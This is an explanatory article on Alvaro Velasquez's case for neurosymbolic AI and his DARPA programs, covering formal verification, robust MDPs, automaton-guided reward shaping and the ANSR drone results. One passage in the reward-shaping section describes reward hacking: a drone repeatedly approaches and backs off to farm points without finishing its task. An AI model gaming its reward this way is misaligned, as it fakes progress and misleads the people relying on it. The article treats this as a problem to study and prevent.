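# Alvaro Velasquez on neurosymbolic AI for assured, trustworthy autonomy

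## Who is Alvaro Velasquez, and what does he claim for neurosymbolic AI?

Alvaro Velasquez is a computer scientist who believes the key to trustworthy autonomous machines, such as drones and self-driving cars, is neurosymbolic artificial intelligence (AI). This combines neural networks, which are programs that learn from data, with symbolic reasoning, in which a program works with explicit rules, maps, equations or logical formulas that people can read and check. Velasquez expects the combination to need less data than a neural network alone, handle unexpected situations better, and let engineers prove things about how a machine will behave. From 2022 to 2025 he directed research funding to this idea at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. He now teaches at the University of Colorado Boulder and runs a company, Neurosymbolic Intelligence.

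### From circuits to autonomy

Velasquez came to the subject from formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses mathematical proof to check whether a design meets its requirements. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he took his doctorate at the University of Central Florida in May 2018, on a fellowship for using formal methods to synthesize new kinds of computing hardware. In synthesis, the designer states what a circuit must compute and an algorithm searches for a circuit that provably computes it. Velasquez was technical lead for AI at the Air Force Research Laboratory from June 2018 to July 2022, and there he applied synthesis to behaviour. In his 2019 paper on "policy synthesis for verifiable control", an algorithm produces a decision rule instead of a circuit.

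Velasquez joined DARPA in August 2022 and took over Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), which DARPA (2022) had announced that June under another manager, Sandeep Neema. The notes to a DARPA podcast episode, *The model (and simulation) researcher* (2022), describe the inheritance as serendipitous. They also mention his idea for a next project, which was to transfer knowledge with neurosymbolic methods so that military modelling and simulation could make more use of machine learning. A program on transfer from simulation, TIAMAT, followed in fiscal year 2024. By his own count, he secured and led more than $200 million of research at the agency across 67 teams.

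The Boulder post also dates from August 2022, so he held both jobs for three years. His University of Colorado Boulder staff page still gives him the DARPA title, but Velasquez says that work ended in August 2025, when he became chief executive of Neurosymbolic Intelligence. The company is building a foundation model (a large network that others can adapt to many tasks) for logistics. A month before becoming chief executive, he co-wrote *Foundation Models for Logistics* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025), which aims at planning interfaces that are both conversational and certifiable. DARPA now funds his research on AI alignment. He has been a researcher in the field, one of its larger funders and the head of a firm named after it, and these roles are relevant to how much weight his forecasts for the field deserve.

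### The basic terms

Suppose a drone has to photograph a bridge and fly home without ever crossing the airspace over a hospital. No engineer can write down which patterns of pixels make up a bridge, so the drone uses a neural network to recognize it. The network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights over thousands of labelled pictures until the function outputs "bridge" for pictures of bridges. What the network has learned is spread across the weights, and nobody can read it from them. By contrast, an engineer can enter the hospital's airspace as a line on a map, with a rule that the drone turns back before the line. That rule is a symbolic representation, and a second engineer can check it.

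Flying also takes a series of choices, each of which changes the situation for the next. Researchers usually model this as a Markov decision process (MDP), with a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, transition probabilities *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) and a reward *R*(*s*, *a*). For the drone, a state could be its square on a grid, its battery charge and whether it has taken the photograph yet. An action is a move to a neighbouring square. The probabilities *P* allow for wind, which may push the drone off course, and the reward might be 1 for arriving home with the picture and 0 otherwise. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so anything in the past that still matters, such as whether the drone has taken the photograph, has to be part of the state.

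A policy is the rule by which the drone picks an action in each state. In reinforcement learning the drone, or a simulated copy of it, finds its policy by trial and error, adjusting it to raise the expected sum

E[*R*₀ + γ*R*₁ + γ²*R*₂ + …],

in which *R*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and γ, a number a little below 1, makes early rewards count for more than late ones.

A high expected reward does not keep the drone away from the hospital. If intrusions cost it nothing, or cost less than the time they save, the best policy will include some. A specification states the requirement directly. In temporal logic, a notation for claims about sequences of events, the drone's could read

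G ¬hospital ∧ F (photo ∧ F home).

G means "always" and F means "eventually", so the drone is never over the hospital, and it eventually takes the photograph and later reaches home.

Verification computes whether a system meets its specification in every behaviour the model allows, whereas testing samples only some of those behaviours. Suppose the policy leads the drone through five squares beside the hospital, and in each one a gust has a 2 percent chance of pushing it over the line. The chance of a clean passage is 0.98⁵, or about 90 percent. An engineer can prove that figure, and the proof is a guarantee in the sense that matters for Velasquez's work because it holds under stated assumptions. If real gusts push the drone over the line 5 percent of the time, the chance falls to 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent, even though the proof contains no mistake. Tests can also miss problems. A drone that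 strays on 3 percent of its flights still has about a one in twenty chance of completing a hundred test flights without straying. Engineers therefore combine proofs, tests and analyses, and call the combined evidence assurance.

### The argument for a hybrid

Velasquez (2022) makes the general case most fully in *Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*, the slides of a tutorial for the AAAI conference, a large annual meeting of AI researchers. (The date on the title slide is wrong. The same slide gives his DARPA post, which he took up in August 2022, and his CV puts the tutorial in February 2023.) He assigns symbolic methods to "automation" in environments that the designers know beforehand, and neural methods to "autonomy" in environments that they do not. For example, a robot arm on an assembly line can run on rules, but a drone over an unfamiliar city encounters things that its rules don't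 cover.

DARPA's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), the call for proposals for the program Velasquez inherited, describes the limits and strengths of symbolic systems. They handle raw sensor data poorly, and their rules tend to be incomplete when something unanticipated happens. Adding more rules has not worked well. Cyc, a decades-long attempt to encode common sense, has tens of millions of rules and is still inadequate for many real tasks. However, engineers can take a symbolic system apart, reuse the pieces and verify them, and they have used symbolic methods to harden critical systems against cyber attack.

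Learning fills the gap but has drawbacks, and Velasquez dwells longest on its need for data. OpenAI Five, which beat world-class players at the video game Dota, learned from 45,000 years' worth of play. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the game StarCraft, drew on 971,000 replays of games between strong human players. Military simulators cannot supply experience on that scale. Velasquez says that one run takes minutes in the simulators AFSIM and OPSIM and hours in AWSIM, and that ten million runs would take years. His estimate is right, since ten million consecutive runs would take 19 years at one minute each and more than 1,100 years at one hour each. Running a thousand copies side by side would cut those times to a week and about fourteen months, so the obstacle is partly one of money and computers.

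The next difficulty he raises is the reward. If the drone gets its single point only for completing the mission, an untrained drone flying at random will almost never get it, and so will have nothing to learn from. Designers therefore shape the reward, for instance by giving a fraction of a point each time the drone approaches the bridge. The drone may then learn to approach, back off and approach again endlessly, collecting points without ever taking the picture, which is called reward hacking. Part of Velasquez's own research addresses this with finite automata, small state machines that track how much of a task is done and can reward real progress.

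Learned behaviour is also easy to disrupt. Velasquez cites an experiment by Adam Gleave and colleagues in which one simulated figure had to run past another. The blocker won 86 percent of the time by falling to the ground, which the runner's training had not prepared it for. According to DARPA, engineers who find such a defect in a network can do little except retrain it, with no assurance that retraining will remove the defect or avoid introducing another.

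Velasquez illustrates the real-world stakes with two car crashes from 2016. In the fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, "the camera failed to recognize the white truck against a bright sky". In the other, a Google self-driving car "assumed that the bus would yield" as it merged back into traffic. He places "symbolic representation" and "neural representation" beside the two cases, presumably because the first failure was one of perception and the second one of reasoning about another driver. The crashes work well as motivation but are weaker evidence for a hybrid system. A verified rule against hitting trucks doesn't help when the camera fails to detect the truck, and "buses yield" is the kind of false premise a programmer could write into a symbolic system.

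Velasquez proposes combining neural networks with symbolic methods so that each makes up for the other's weaknesses, and he sorts the approaches into three groups. Some researchers go from neurons to symbols by training a network and then extracting a short program or finite-state controller that they can verify. Others go from symbols to neurons, for example by turning a logical formula into a smooth function so that they can train a network towards satisfying the formula. A third group uses both representations side by side. He expects such designs to improve reliability, safety, efficiency, robustness and trust, as well as performance on data unlike the training data.

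In 2023 he could cite some early results in support, the most striking from a system that needed a hundredth of the usual data. But that system answered questions about pictures, and in the abstract of a 2022 talk, published on Stony Brook University's *Alvaro Velasquez, PHD*, he distinguishes neurosymbolic autonomy from conventional problems such as classification. A drone's errors accumulate from one step to the next, unlike a picture classifier's. More than three years later, specialists still treat the general claim as a conjecture. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) call it a "research hypothesis" that explicit logical knowledge would let smaller models learn from less data. They do report encouraging results on generalization in tidy settings such as sorting, adding longer numbers than those in training, and the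 Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Velasquez has meanwhile pressed the efficiency claim further in *Neurosymbolic AI as an antithesis to scaling laws* (Velasquez, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025).

### Trust in an underspecified task

Much of the military case for neurosymbolic AI depends on trust. In DARPA's news release *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023), Velasquez informally describes trust as confidence in an autonomous system's ability to perform "an underspecified task", and says that combining neural learning with symbolic reasoning is the key to achieving it. DARPA had already printed the sentence word for word in the call for proposals of 1 June 2022, before he joined the agency.

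The definition is a sound description of trust between people. A commander who sends out a scout does not list every eventuality, and trusts the scout to handle what the order leaves out. But the definition is hard to reconcile with proof, because a proof needs a full specification and this kind of trust concerns what the specification leaves out. Verification can establish that the drone stays out of the hospital's airspace, because the boundary is marked on the map. It cannot establish whether the drone will act sensibly when it finds the bridge gone and a crowd on the river bank, because no formula defines what would be sensible.

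The call for proposals partly eases the tension. DARPA considers a system trustworthy if it withstands disturbances, if an assurance framework supplies several kinds of evidence about its safety and risks, and if it is predictable "with respect to some specification". The word "some" allows engineers to prove that the system meets the few requirements they can write down exactly, and to rely on tests and risk estimates for the rest. That is a reasonable way to build a drone, but it means that "assured" can describe claims of very different strength, so readers have to ask which part of the task the proof covers.

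Even the part with a full specification can go wrong. Marra and colleagues point out that a guarantee serves the user only if the formula captures what the user wanted and the system's symbols have the meanings intended in the formula. Otherwise, a system can provably meet its specification and still do the wrong thing.

### Problems that his own slides leave open

Velasquez acknowledges that the second condition is difficult to meet. On his last slide, he asks how a system could learn "semantically meaningful symbols" and how anyone could reason about neurons and symbols at the same time. Both questions remain open. Marra and colleagues illustrate the first question with a driving system that must stop for red lights and pedestrians. Because both require the same action, the network can classify pedestrians as red lights and still obey every rule. The error becomes apparent when someone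 reuses the network in an emergency vehicle, which may cross red lights but must still stop for people. The drone could fail in the same way. If it has to avoid hospitals and power lines, it may learn one symbol for both, then fly into a power line when its operators allow it to land at a hospital.

The most direct remedy is to have people label the intermediate concepts during training, so that the network applies "hospital" only to hospitals. This takes labour and gives up part of the saving in data that made the hybrid attractive. Adding more logical constraints takes less work but is less reliable. For example, Marra and colleagues describe a network that sees three handwritten digits and learns only that the first two must add up to the third. It can satisfy this rule perfectly by reading every image as zero.

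Reasoning over both parts at once can take too much computation. When a network outputs probabilities for its symbols, calculating the exact probability that the specification holds can require a sum over all combinations of true and false. Thirty symbols already give more than a billion combinations. Some encodings shrink the sum in many cases, and approximate methods can give upper and lower bounds that tighten the longer they run, but no known method is fast in general.

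Velasquez also asked what an "ImageNET moment" would look like for the field. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs on which a neural network outperformed its competitors by so much in 2012 that most computer vision researchers changed their approach. Neurosymbolic AI had no such result in 2023, and he suggested that powerful new neural architectures might make one possible. His slides illustrate these architectures with an image generator whose test prompts included a plate with no bananas on it.

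A breakthrough of that kind would need an agreed measure, and he lists the lack of metrics as a separate problem. Researchers still do much of their testing on artificial puzzles such as adding handwritten digits, and accuracy on these puzzles does little to show how useful a proof is. For example, one drone might have a proof that it avoids the hospital on 99 percent of flights if the wind figures are right, while another might have no proof but have avoided the hospital on 999 of 1,000 test flights. The field has no accepted way to rank the two.

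## How can a learning agent come with a guarantee?

A proof like the first drone's is easiest to get if the drone does not learn. If engineers can model the drone and its surroundings as an MDP, they can have an algorithm compute a policy from that model and can prove properties of the policy before take-off. Velasquez (2019) took this approach in *Steady-State Policy Synthesis for Verifiable Control*. In later papers, he and various co-authors allowed for errors in the model and then added learning, and the kind of claim they could prove changed as they did so.

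### Limits on long-run behaviour

The 2019 paper concerns the share of time an agent spends in particular states over an indefinitely long run. In the main example, a robot on a 16-square grid is trying to contact a satellite. It must spend at least 70 percent of its time on four squares with a communication link and between 1 and 10 percent at a rendezvous point, and it must never enter any of the three radioactive squares. Within those limits, it should recharge as often as possible. The algorithm found a policy that puts the robot on the link squares 71.0 percent of the time and at the rendezvous point 1.8 percent.

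The share of time that an agent spends in state *s* taking action *a* is the share it spends in *s* multiplied by the probability that it picks *a* there. Both factors are unknown, and equations with products of unknowns are hard to solve. Velasquez therefore treats the whole product as a single unknown, *x*(*s*, *a*). This turns the task into a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve efficiently. The program maximizes the average reward, Σ *x*(*s*, *a*) *R*(*s*, *a*), under three conditions:

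- Σₐ *x*(*s′*, *a*) = Σₛ,ₐ *x*(*s*, *a*) *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) for every state *s′*, so the agent arrives in each state as often as it acts there.
- All the *x*(*s*, *a*) add up to 1.
- For each restricted set of states, the sum of *x*(*s*, *a*) over that set lies between the required bounds.

Dividing *x*(*s*, *a*) by the total for state *s* then gives the probability with which the policy should choose *a* in *s*.

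Suppose a drone either patrols or recharges, always leaves the charger after one step, and must spend at least 20 percent of its time recharging. At each patrol step, it can stay on patrol or fly to the charger. If every flight succeeds, the drone leaves the charger as often as it flies there, so the two actions take up equal shares of its time. To maximize patrol time, the program sets both shares to 0.2, which leaves 0.6 for staying on patrol. The drone then patrols 0.8 of the time and should fly to the charger with probability 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 at each patrol step.

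These equations can also have meaningless solutions. If the drone were able to stay on the charger, values of 0.8 for staying on patrol and 0.2 for staying on the charger would satisfy every condition, but a drone with that policy would never leave the place where it started. Velasquez excludes such cases by adding constraints that describe an imaginary fluid. It flows out of one state along the moves that the policy uses, and every other state has to absorb some of it, so the fluid must reach them all. A second fluid, flowing backwards, ensures that the agent can also return. He proves that the full program has a solution if and only if some policy meets the limits and lets the agent get from any state to any other.

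In theory the method is fast, because its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. In his experiments, the quicker of two solvers took 0.76 seconds for 1,000 states and 550 seconds for 10,000, about 700 times as long. Tracking only a drone's position on a 100-by-100 grid already takes 10,000 states, and adding ten levels of battery charge would raise that to 100,000.

The speed depends on letting the policy choose at random. A drone that always does the same thing on patrol either never recharges or flies to the charger every time and spends half its time there. Velasquez proves that finding such fixed policies is NP-hard, and nobody knows an efficient general method for NP-hard problems.

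A more practical limitation is that the 20 percent is an average. The drone's patrols last four steps on average, but about 6 percent of them (0.75¹⁰) last more than ten. If the battery lasts only ten steps, the drone will soon run out of power and crash. An engineer who anticipates this can prevent it by making battery charge part of the state and requiring the battery to be empty zero percent of the time, though this makes the program larger.

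Shares of time also cannot express order, such as photographing the bridge before flying home, but temporal logic can. *Controller Synthesis for Omega-Regular and Steady-State Specifications* (Velasquez, Trivedi and colleagues, 2021) combines the two kinds of requirement. Its algorithm finds a fixed policy by integer linear programming, so it loses the fast running time. *Steady-State Planning in Expected Reward Multichain MDPs* (Atia and Velasquez, 2020) had already extended the original guarantees to models in which an agent can end up in one of several separate regions and never leave it. Other researchers have since worked on the problem, and *Steady-State Strategy Synthesis for Swarms of Autonomous Agents* (2025) extends it to several agents.

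### When the model is wrong

All these results take the transition probabilities as given. If the drone reaches the charger with probability *p* at each patrol step, it spends *p*/(1 + *p*) of its time there, which is 20 percent for *p* = 0.25. The proof assumes that every flight to the charger succeeds. If wind makes half of the flights fail and leaves the drone on patrol, *p* drops to 0.125 and the share falls to 11 percent.

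An engineer who knows only that at most half of the flights will fail can plan for the worst case. If the drone tries to fly to the charger with probability 0.5, it still recharges 20 percent of the time when half of its flights fail. On calm days, this caution reduces its patrol time from 80 to 67 percent, because it spends a third of its time on the charger.

Wang, Velasquez and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, developed a general theory of this kind of caution. They replace the single set of transition probabilities with an uncertainty set 𝒫, which contains every model that the engineer considers possible. Each policy gets the long-run average reward that it would earn under the worst model in 𝒫, and the best policy is the one for which this figure is highest. (The drone only illustrates the idea. Their method maximizes one worst-case average and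 does not put a separate floor under recharging time.)

The set has several standard definitions. In the contamination model, for example, the engineer's probabilities apply except in some fraction of cases, where anything can happen. For the drone's flights, that fraction would be one half. Other definitions include every distribution within a certain distance of the engineer's estimate.

Most earlier theory had dealt with rewards discounted by the factor γ, which is awkward for a patrol with no end. Wang and colleagues prove that the discounted problem approaches the average one as γ approaches 1, and that once γ is large enough, any policy that is best for the first is also best for the second. They also solve the average problem directly, through an equation of the form

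*g* + *V*(*s*) = maxₐ [*R*(*s*, *a*) + min Σ *p*(*s′*) *V*(*s′*)],

in which *g* is the worst-case average reward, *V*(*s*) measures how good a starting point *s* is, and the minimum runs over all distributions *p* that 𝒫 allows for that state and action. Their algorithm starts from a guess at *V*, improves it repeatedly and provably arrives at the best policy. They show as well that a model which changes from step to step is no worse than the worst fixed one, so the engineer need not plan separately for shifting winds.

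Later papers bring the theory closer to learning. *Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2023), from the same group, addresses how to learn such policies from experience, without a model of the transitions. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Policy Evaluation for Robust Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses how much data it takes to estimate a policy's worst case. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) covers models with several separate regions.

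The engineer still has to decide how large the uncertainty set should be. If 60 percent of flights fail instead of 50, even the cautious drone recharges only 17 percent of the time. To allow for a 75 percent failure rate, it would have to attempt the flight at every patrol step and would spend half its time on the charger in calm weather. Above 75 percent, no policy reaches the target. The engineer can calculate how much patrol time each margin of safety takes up, but needs measurements of real wind to choose the right margin.

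### Tasks with a history

Velasquez's work on learning relies mainly on finite automata. For example, an automaton for the task "reach A, then B, and never enter C" needs four states: nothing done yet, A reached, task complete, and failed. Reaching A moves the automaton from the first state to the second, and then reaching B completes the task. Entering C before the task is complete moves it to the failed state, which it cannot leave. A labelling function *L* connects the automaton to the drone by listing which of the symbols A, B and C apply in each state of the MDP.

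Without the automaton, the reward is not Markovian. A drone that arrives at B should get its point only if it has already been to A, which can't be determined from its position alone. The solution is to combine the MDP state *s* and the automaton state *q* into a pair (*s*, *q*), which serves as the state of a larger MDP. When the drone moves to *s′*, the automaton moves to δ(*q*, *L*(*s′*)), where δ is the automaton's transition table. The pair contains all the history needed to determine the reward, so ordinary reinforcement learning applies again. On a map of 100 squares, the larger MDP has 400 states.

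Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines in 2018. A reward machine is an automaton that can issue a reward at any transition, not only at the end. An agent can use the machine's structure to learn a separate policy for each stage of the task.

Under this translation, the drone earns its point on exactly those runs that satisfy the specification, but it will not necessarily learn to satisfy it as reliably as possible. Suppose a short route succeeds 90 percent of the time and takes 10 steps, while a longer one succeeds 99 percent of the time and takes 30. With γ = 0.99, the short route is worth 0.9 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.81, and the long one only 0.73, so the learner should prefer the riskier route. Proofs about learning also have limits. Simple methods that store a value for every state and action converge to the best policy if they keep trying everything, but only as training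 continues indefinitely. This result does not bound a drone's failures after a week of training, and it does not extend in general to neural networks.

### Help with learning

Automata also help with sparse rewards, such as the drone's single point for a completed mission. *Non-Markovian Rewards Expressed in LTL* (2021) describes a way to give a planner intermediate rewards based on the automaton without changing which policy is best. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved the general principle in 1999, showing that a designer can safely reward the change in some measure of progress. The drone gains reward by approaching the bridge and loses the same amount by backing off.

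*Multi-Agent Tree Search with Dynamic Reward Shaping* (Velasquez, Bissey and colleagues, 2022) illustrates a weakness of fixed bonuses. Suppose an agent can complete its task by seeing *a* twice or *b* twice. The automaton is symmetrical, so both routes earn the same bonuses even if a second *b* hardly ever appears, which the agent can discover only from experience.

*Dynamic Automaton-Guided Reward Shaping for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Velasquez, Bissey and colleagues, 2021) had already proposed a solution for a single agent. Monte Carlo tree search simulates many possible continuations from the present state and explores the promising ones further before making a move. The paper's version also records how often each transition of the automaton has been part of a successful run, and steers the search towards transitions with a good record. Because the automaton is small, each transition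 stands for many situations in the world, so the agent can gather useful statistics quickly. The agent can also reuse them in another environment with the same objective.

In *Verification-Guided Tree Search*, Velasquez and Melcer (2020) tested an early version on a 10-by-10 grid modelled on the game Minecraft. The agent had to collect wood, turn it into three tools at a factory and return home to build a house. It could carry only two pieces of wood at a time, so it had to make at least two trips, and it got a reward only if it finished within 100 steps. Over 100 random layouts, the guided search did better than an ordinary tree search with the same kind of neural network. This is evidence of faster learning in a small simulated world. The automaton defines success exactly, but the statistics only guide the search, and the experiment doesn't establish a limit on how often a trained agent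 will fail.

*Automaton-Guided Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shukla, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023), which Velasquez co-wrote, uses the automaton to construct a series of easier practice tasks. The agent has to collect two trees and a rock and then craft a pogo stick. It might first learn to collect one tree in a smaller world, then start the next task with the neural network it has already trained. In a second version, agents learn several of these tasks in parallel and pool the results.

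Both versions learned faster than five alternatives, including learning from scratch and two methods based on automata. Their lead over the best alternative was statistically significant after 10 million interactions. When the researchers added errors to the description of the world, the parallel version still learned the task in 2.5 million interactions. They say it usually takes about 100 million, though that figure comes from an earlier paper. The method also outperformed the alternatives on a simulated wheeled robot and robot arm.

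The rule for choosing a curriculum has less theoretical support. It scores each step from one practice task to the next by how much closer the step comes to the final task, and picks the curriculum with the smallest average score. But the intermediate terms cancel when the scores are added, so the average depends only on the first task, the last task and the number of tasks. Curricula that match on these three get the same score, even if one orders the tasks in between sensibly and another orders them poorly. Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that the score may not suit every task and want to give it a firmer theoretical basis.

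Both methods require someone to write the objective first. If nobody can, an agent may be able to infer the automaton from the rewards it receives. A list of Velasquez's related papers at the University of Colorado Boulder includes one on inferring probabilistic reward machines this way. However, an inferred machine is an estimate, so proving that a policy satisfies it doesn't guarantee that the policy satisfies the actual objective.

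### What the proofs take for granted

Verification is a small part of the wider field too. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Acharya, Raza and colleagues, 2023), a survey that Velasquez co-wrote, sorts 22 systems by a scheme that resembles the one in his tutorial and comes from an earlier survey by Yu and colleagues. In twelve systems ("learning for reasoning"), a neural network helps a symbolic program make decisions. In nine ("reasoning for learning"), symbolic knowledge guides a neural network that makes the decisions, as in the tree search with automata. In one ("learning-reasoning"), the neural and symbolic parts feed into each other.

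Only two of the 22 appear under verification. One of them, VIPER, extracts a checkable decision tree from a trained network. The proof applies to the tree, so it helps only if the tree controls the machine. Acharya and colleagues list the shortage of verification methods among the field's main gaps. They point out that in early 2023 a human beat a superhuman Go program by exploiting a weakness that adversarial attacks had exposed. They also note that experts still write most logical rules by hand, and they list the problem of getting a network's symbols to mean what the specification intends, which Velasquez raised in his tutorial.

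That last problem affects everything that depends on a labelling function. Velasquez and his co-authors mostly take the function as given, and their experiments barely test it. In the Minecraft-like world, the network received a separate layer of input for each type of object, so it never had to recognize wood or a factory. A drone has to work out its labels from camera images. Suppose its policy provably never enters a square labelled "hospital", but its vision system fails to recognize the hospital on 1 percent of approaches. Over 100 independent approaches, the chance of at least one such failure is 63 percent.

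Labels can also change what a formula means. The formula for the pogo stick forbids "tree" and "rock" from being true at the same time. This makes sense if "tree" is true only when the agent collects a tree. If a programmer made it true whenever the agent is carrying a tree, the same formula would make the task impossible, since the agent needs to carry both a tree and a rock.

The main objection to such guarantees is therefore that a proof can be no better than its model, specification and labels. Andrew Dickson argued more broadly, in a 2024 post on the limits of formal verification for AI safety, that proofs need complete rules, and that nobody has complete rules for the physical world or enough data about its present state to apply them. The same year, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a program for "guaranteed safe AI", which combines a model of the world, a safety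 specification and a verifier. They accept that the model will be imperfect, and want it to include explicit uncertainty that the proof can account for.

Robust MDPs do this on a small scale. The drone's charging flights show that it can work when engineers know what may go wrong and can bound it. Wind is a good candidate because engineers can measure it. Bounding how often a camera will mistake a hospital for an office block is harder, because the rate depends on the weather, the city and the building, and engineers would have to establish it by testing.

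## What did his DARPA programs set out to show, and what have they shown?

Among the programs Velasquez managed, two test his general argument on machines. Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), which he inherited, concerns whether a drone that combines learning with symbolic reasoning can be trusted on a military mission. Transfer from Imprecise and Abstract Models to Autonomous Technologies (TIAMAT), his own program, concerns how quickly a machine trained in simulation can adapt to a real place. His CV lists budgets of $50 million for ANSR and $51.1 million for TIAMAT.

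### A drone that maps a city

ANSR's test mission is reconnaissance in a crowded city. Soldiers now do this by going forward themselves or by steering a drone and watching its video feed. They have to tell adversaries from civilians, work out what people are doing and decide where to look next. In its 2022 call for proposals, DARPA wanted a drone that could do all of this given only an area that a soldier had marked on the map. The drone would produce a "common operating picture", a shared map of people, objects and safe routes. It would also carry an "effects payload", a term that covers weapons, to shorten the time between seeing a target and acting on it. A human supervisor would control the payload's release, but an error in the drone's map could mislead the supervisor.

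DARPA divided the work among several groups of teams. Some write the algorithms, and others look for proofs about them and estimate the remaining risk. Another group builds the simulator and the drone platform. A red team then tries to break the results, for instance by changing how people and vehicles in a scene move, to test the claims of assurance.

DARPA accepted that nobody could analyse everything such a drone might do, so it asked for an "assured region", the part of the drone's possible behaviour in which a proof shows that it meets its specification. Outside that region, the teams have to estimate the risk. The region might cover flights in light wind with a working satellite signal, but leave out storms and jamming. Teams should make it cover as much of the expected mission as they can, and DARPA lets them do so by changing either the system or the specification. Relaxing a rule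 from "stay 50 metres from the hospital" to "stay 10 metres away" enlarges the region without making the drone any safer, so the region's size means little without the specification.

DARPA conceded that trustworthiness is hard to quantify, but it set some numerical targets. Performance should fall by less than 5 percent when the red team varies the scene. For example, if the drone finds 80 of 100 cars in scenes like those it trained on, it should still find more than 76 after the changes. Meeting that target would be good evidence of robustness, but the drone could still do much worse on a single flight, or under a change the red team had not thought of.

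DARPA also wanted a tenfold improvement over existing systems. The baseline was a remotely piloted drone with the best machine learning of the time, which DARPA expected to recognize about 60 percent of objects. Accuracy can't exceed 100 percent, so the target presumably refers to quantities such as errors or time. If it refers to errors, the new drone would have to cut them from about 40 percent to 4 percent, which means recognizing about 96 percent of objects.

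The plan had three phases of 18, 15 and 15 months. In the first, teams would test parts of the mission separately in simulation. A drone might choose its own route while the simulator told it exactly what was around it, or interpret the scene while following a safe route that a person had chosen. The second phase would join the parts, and the third would end in live exercises at military sites. Given the planned start in January 2023, the third phase would run from October 2025 to January 2027. Testing the parts separately makes research easier, but most of Velasquez's own proofs also assume perfect perception, so only the later phases could show how much depends on that assumption.

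In September 2023, DARPA named eight organizations to develop the algorithms: Carnegie Mellon, Monash, Vanderbilt, UCLA, UC Berkeley, the University of Central Florida, SRI International and Collins Aerospace. Vanderbilt, Berkeley, SRI and Collins would also work on assurance. Systems & Technology Research (STR) would build the test platform, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory would do the testing. Every organization working on assurance was also developing algorithms, which helps them design systems they can check but leaves Johns Hopkins as the main independent judge.

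### What the ANSR teams have reported

*Simulation-based Scenario Generation for Robust Hybrid AI for Autonomy* (Keno, Pioch and colleagues, 2024) describes the simulator that STR and Microsoft built. The simulator supplies camera images and the kind of information a pilot would get in a briefing, such as the area to search, the likelihood that the target is in each part of it, and the zones to avoid at certain times. The briefing can also describe a target's surroundings, so that a drone can tell which of several identical cars is the target because it has a white garage to its right.

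For ANSR's first evaluation, the simulator generated more than 9,000 variations of search missions in a suburban neighbourhood, with differences in snow, fog, wind, foliage and camera noise. Keno and colleagues left a denser city, complete missions and real flights for later.

If a drone flew 9,000 randomly generated missions without entering a forbidden zone, a statistician could say with 95 percent confidence that it would enter one on fewer than about 1 in 3,000 further missions from the same generator. But that bound might not hold against an enemy, who would look for conditions in which the drone fails.

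Of the teams, Monash's reported the clearest numbers. In *NEUSIS* (2024), Cai, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues tested a simulated drone that had five minutes to find particular cars, such as a red SUV, in a neighbourhood 500 metres square. A find counted if the drone reported the car within five metres of its true position. Their system, also called NEUSIS, uses neural networks to detect cars and classify their type and colour. A symbolic world model combines repeated sightings into a map of probabilities and discards impossible sightings, such as a car inside a wall. A planner then decides which areas to search and for how long, and plots routes around obstacles and forbidden zones.

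NEUSIS found 61.8 percent of the cars. A baseline system, made from an existing object detector and an existing route planner, found 29.6 percent. Cai and colleagues also swapped individual parts between the two systems:

| Planner | Perception | World model | Cars found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | No | 29.6% |
| NEUSIS | Baseline | No | 31.7% |
| Baseline | NEUSIS | No | 36.2% |
| Baseline | NEUSIS | Yes | 36.3% |
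| NEUSIS | NEUSIS | No | 40.3% |
| NEUSIS | NEUSIS | Yes | 61.8% |

The world model made almost no difference with the baseline planner but added more than 21 percentage points with the NEUSIS planner. This supports Velasquez's view that well-matched parts can achieve more together than separately. The baseline planner is also symbolic, so the experiment compares a simple hybrid with a more elaborate one and provides less evidence about whether hybrids beat neural networks.

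This is a tenfold improvement by one measure but not by another. The share of cars found roughly doubled, while the F1 score for the report at the end of the mission, which also penalizes false reports, rose nearly twelvefold, from 4.4 to 52.1. But the baseline located each car from a single point at the centre of a box drawn around it. In a separate test with other neural networks, Cai and colleagues raised the score from 5.4 to 25.3 just by using the distances to all of the car's visible pixels. Much of the twelvefold gain may therefore come from better geometry rather than symbolic reasoning.

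NEUSIS also made many mistakes. On average, about 31 percent of the reports it sent during flight were wrong, which would be alarming in an armed drone. Its task was also much easier than ANSR's full mission. It started with a correct map of the buildings, trees and roads, and it had to distinguish two types of car in eight colours, not combatants from civilians. An engineer could check that its planned routes avoid the forbidden zones on the map, but that check would not detect a crane that went up after the map was made.

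Other teams have published less about their results. SRI's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (DARPA)* describes a $5.4 million project to combine large neural models with logic programming, but gives no results. ANSR money has also gone into tools for checking neural networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), the report on a contest between such tools, acknowledges support from the program.

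The Johns Hopkins results, which would show whether any team has met the 5 percent target, do not appear to be public, and neither does any account of a live exercise. The military often doesn't publish test results, so their absence doesn't mean the program failed, but outsiders can't assume the targets have been met.

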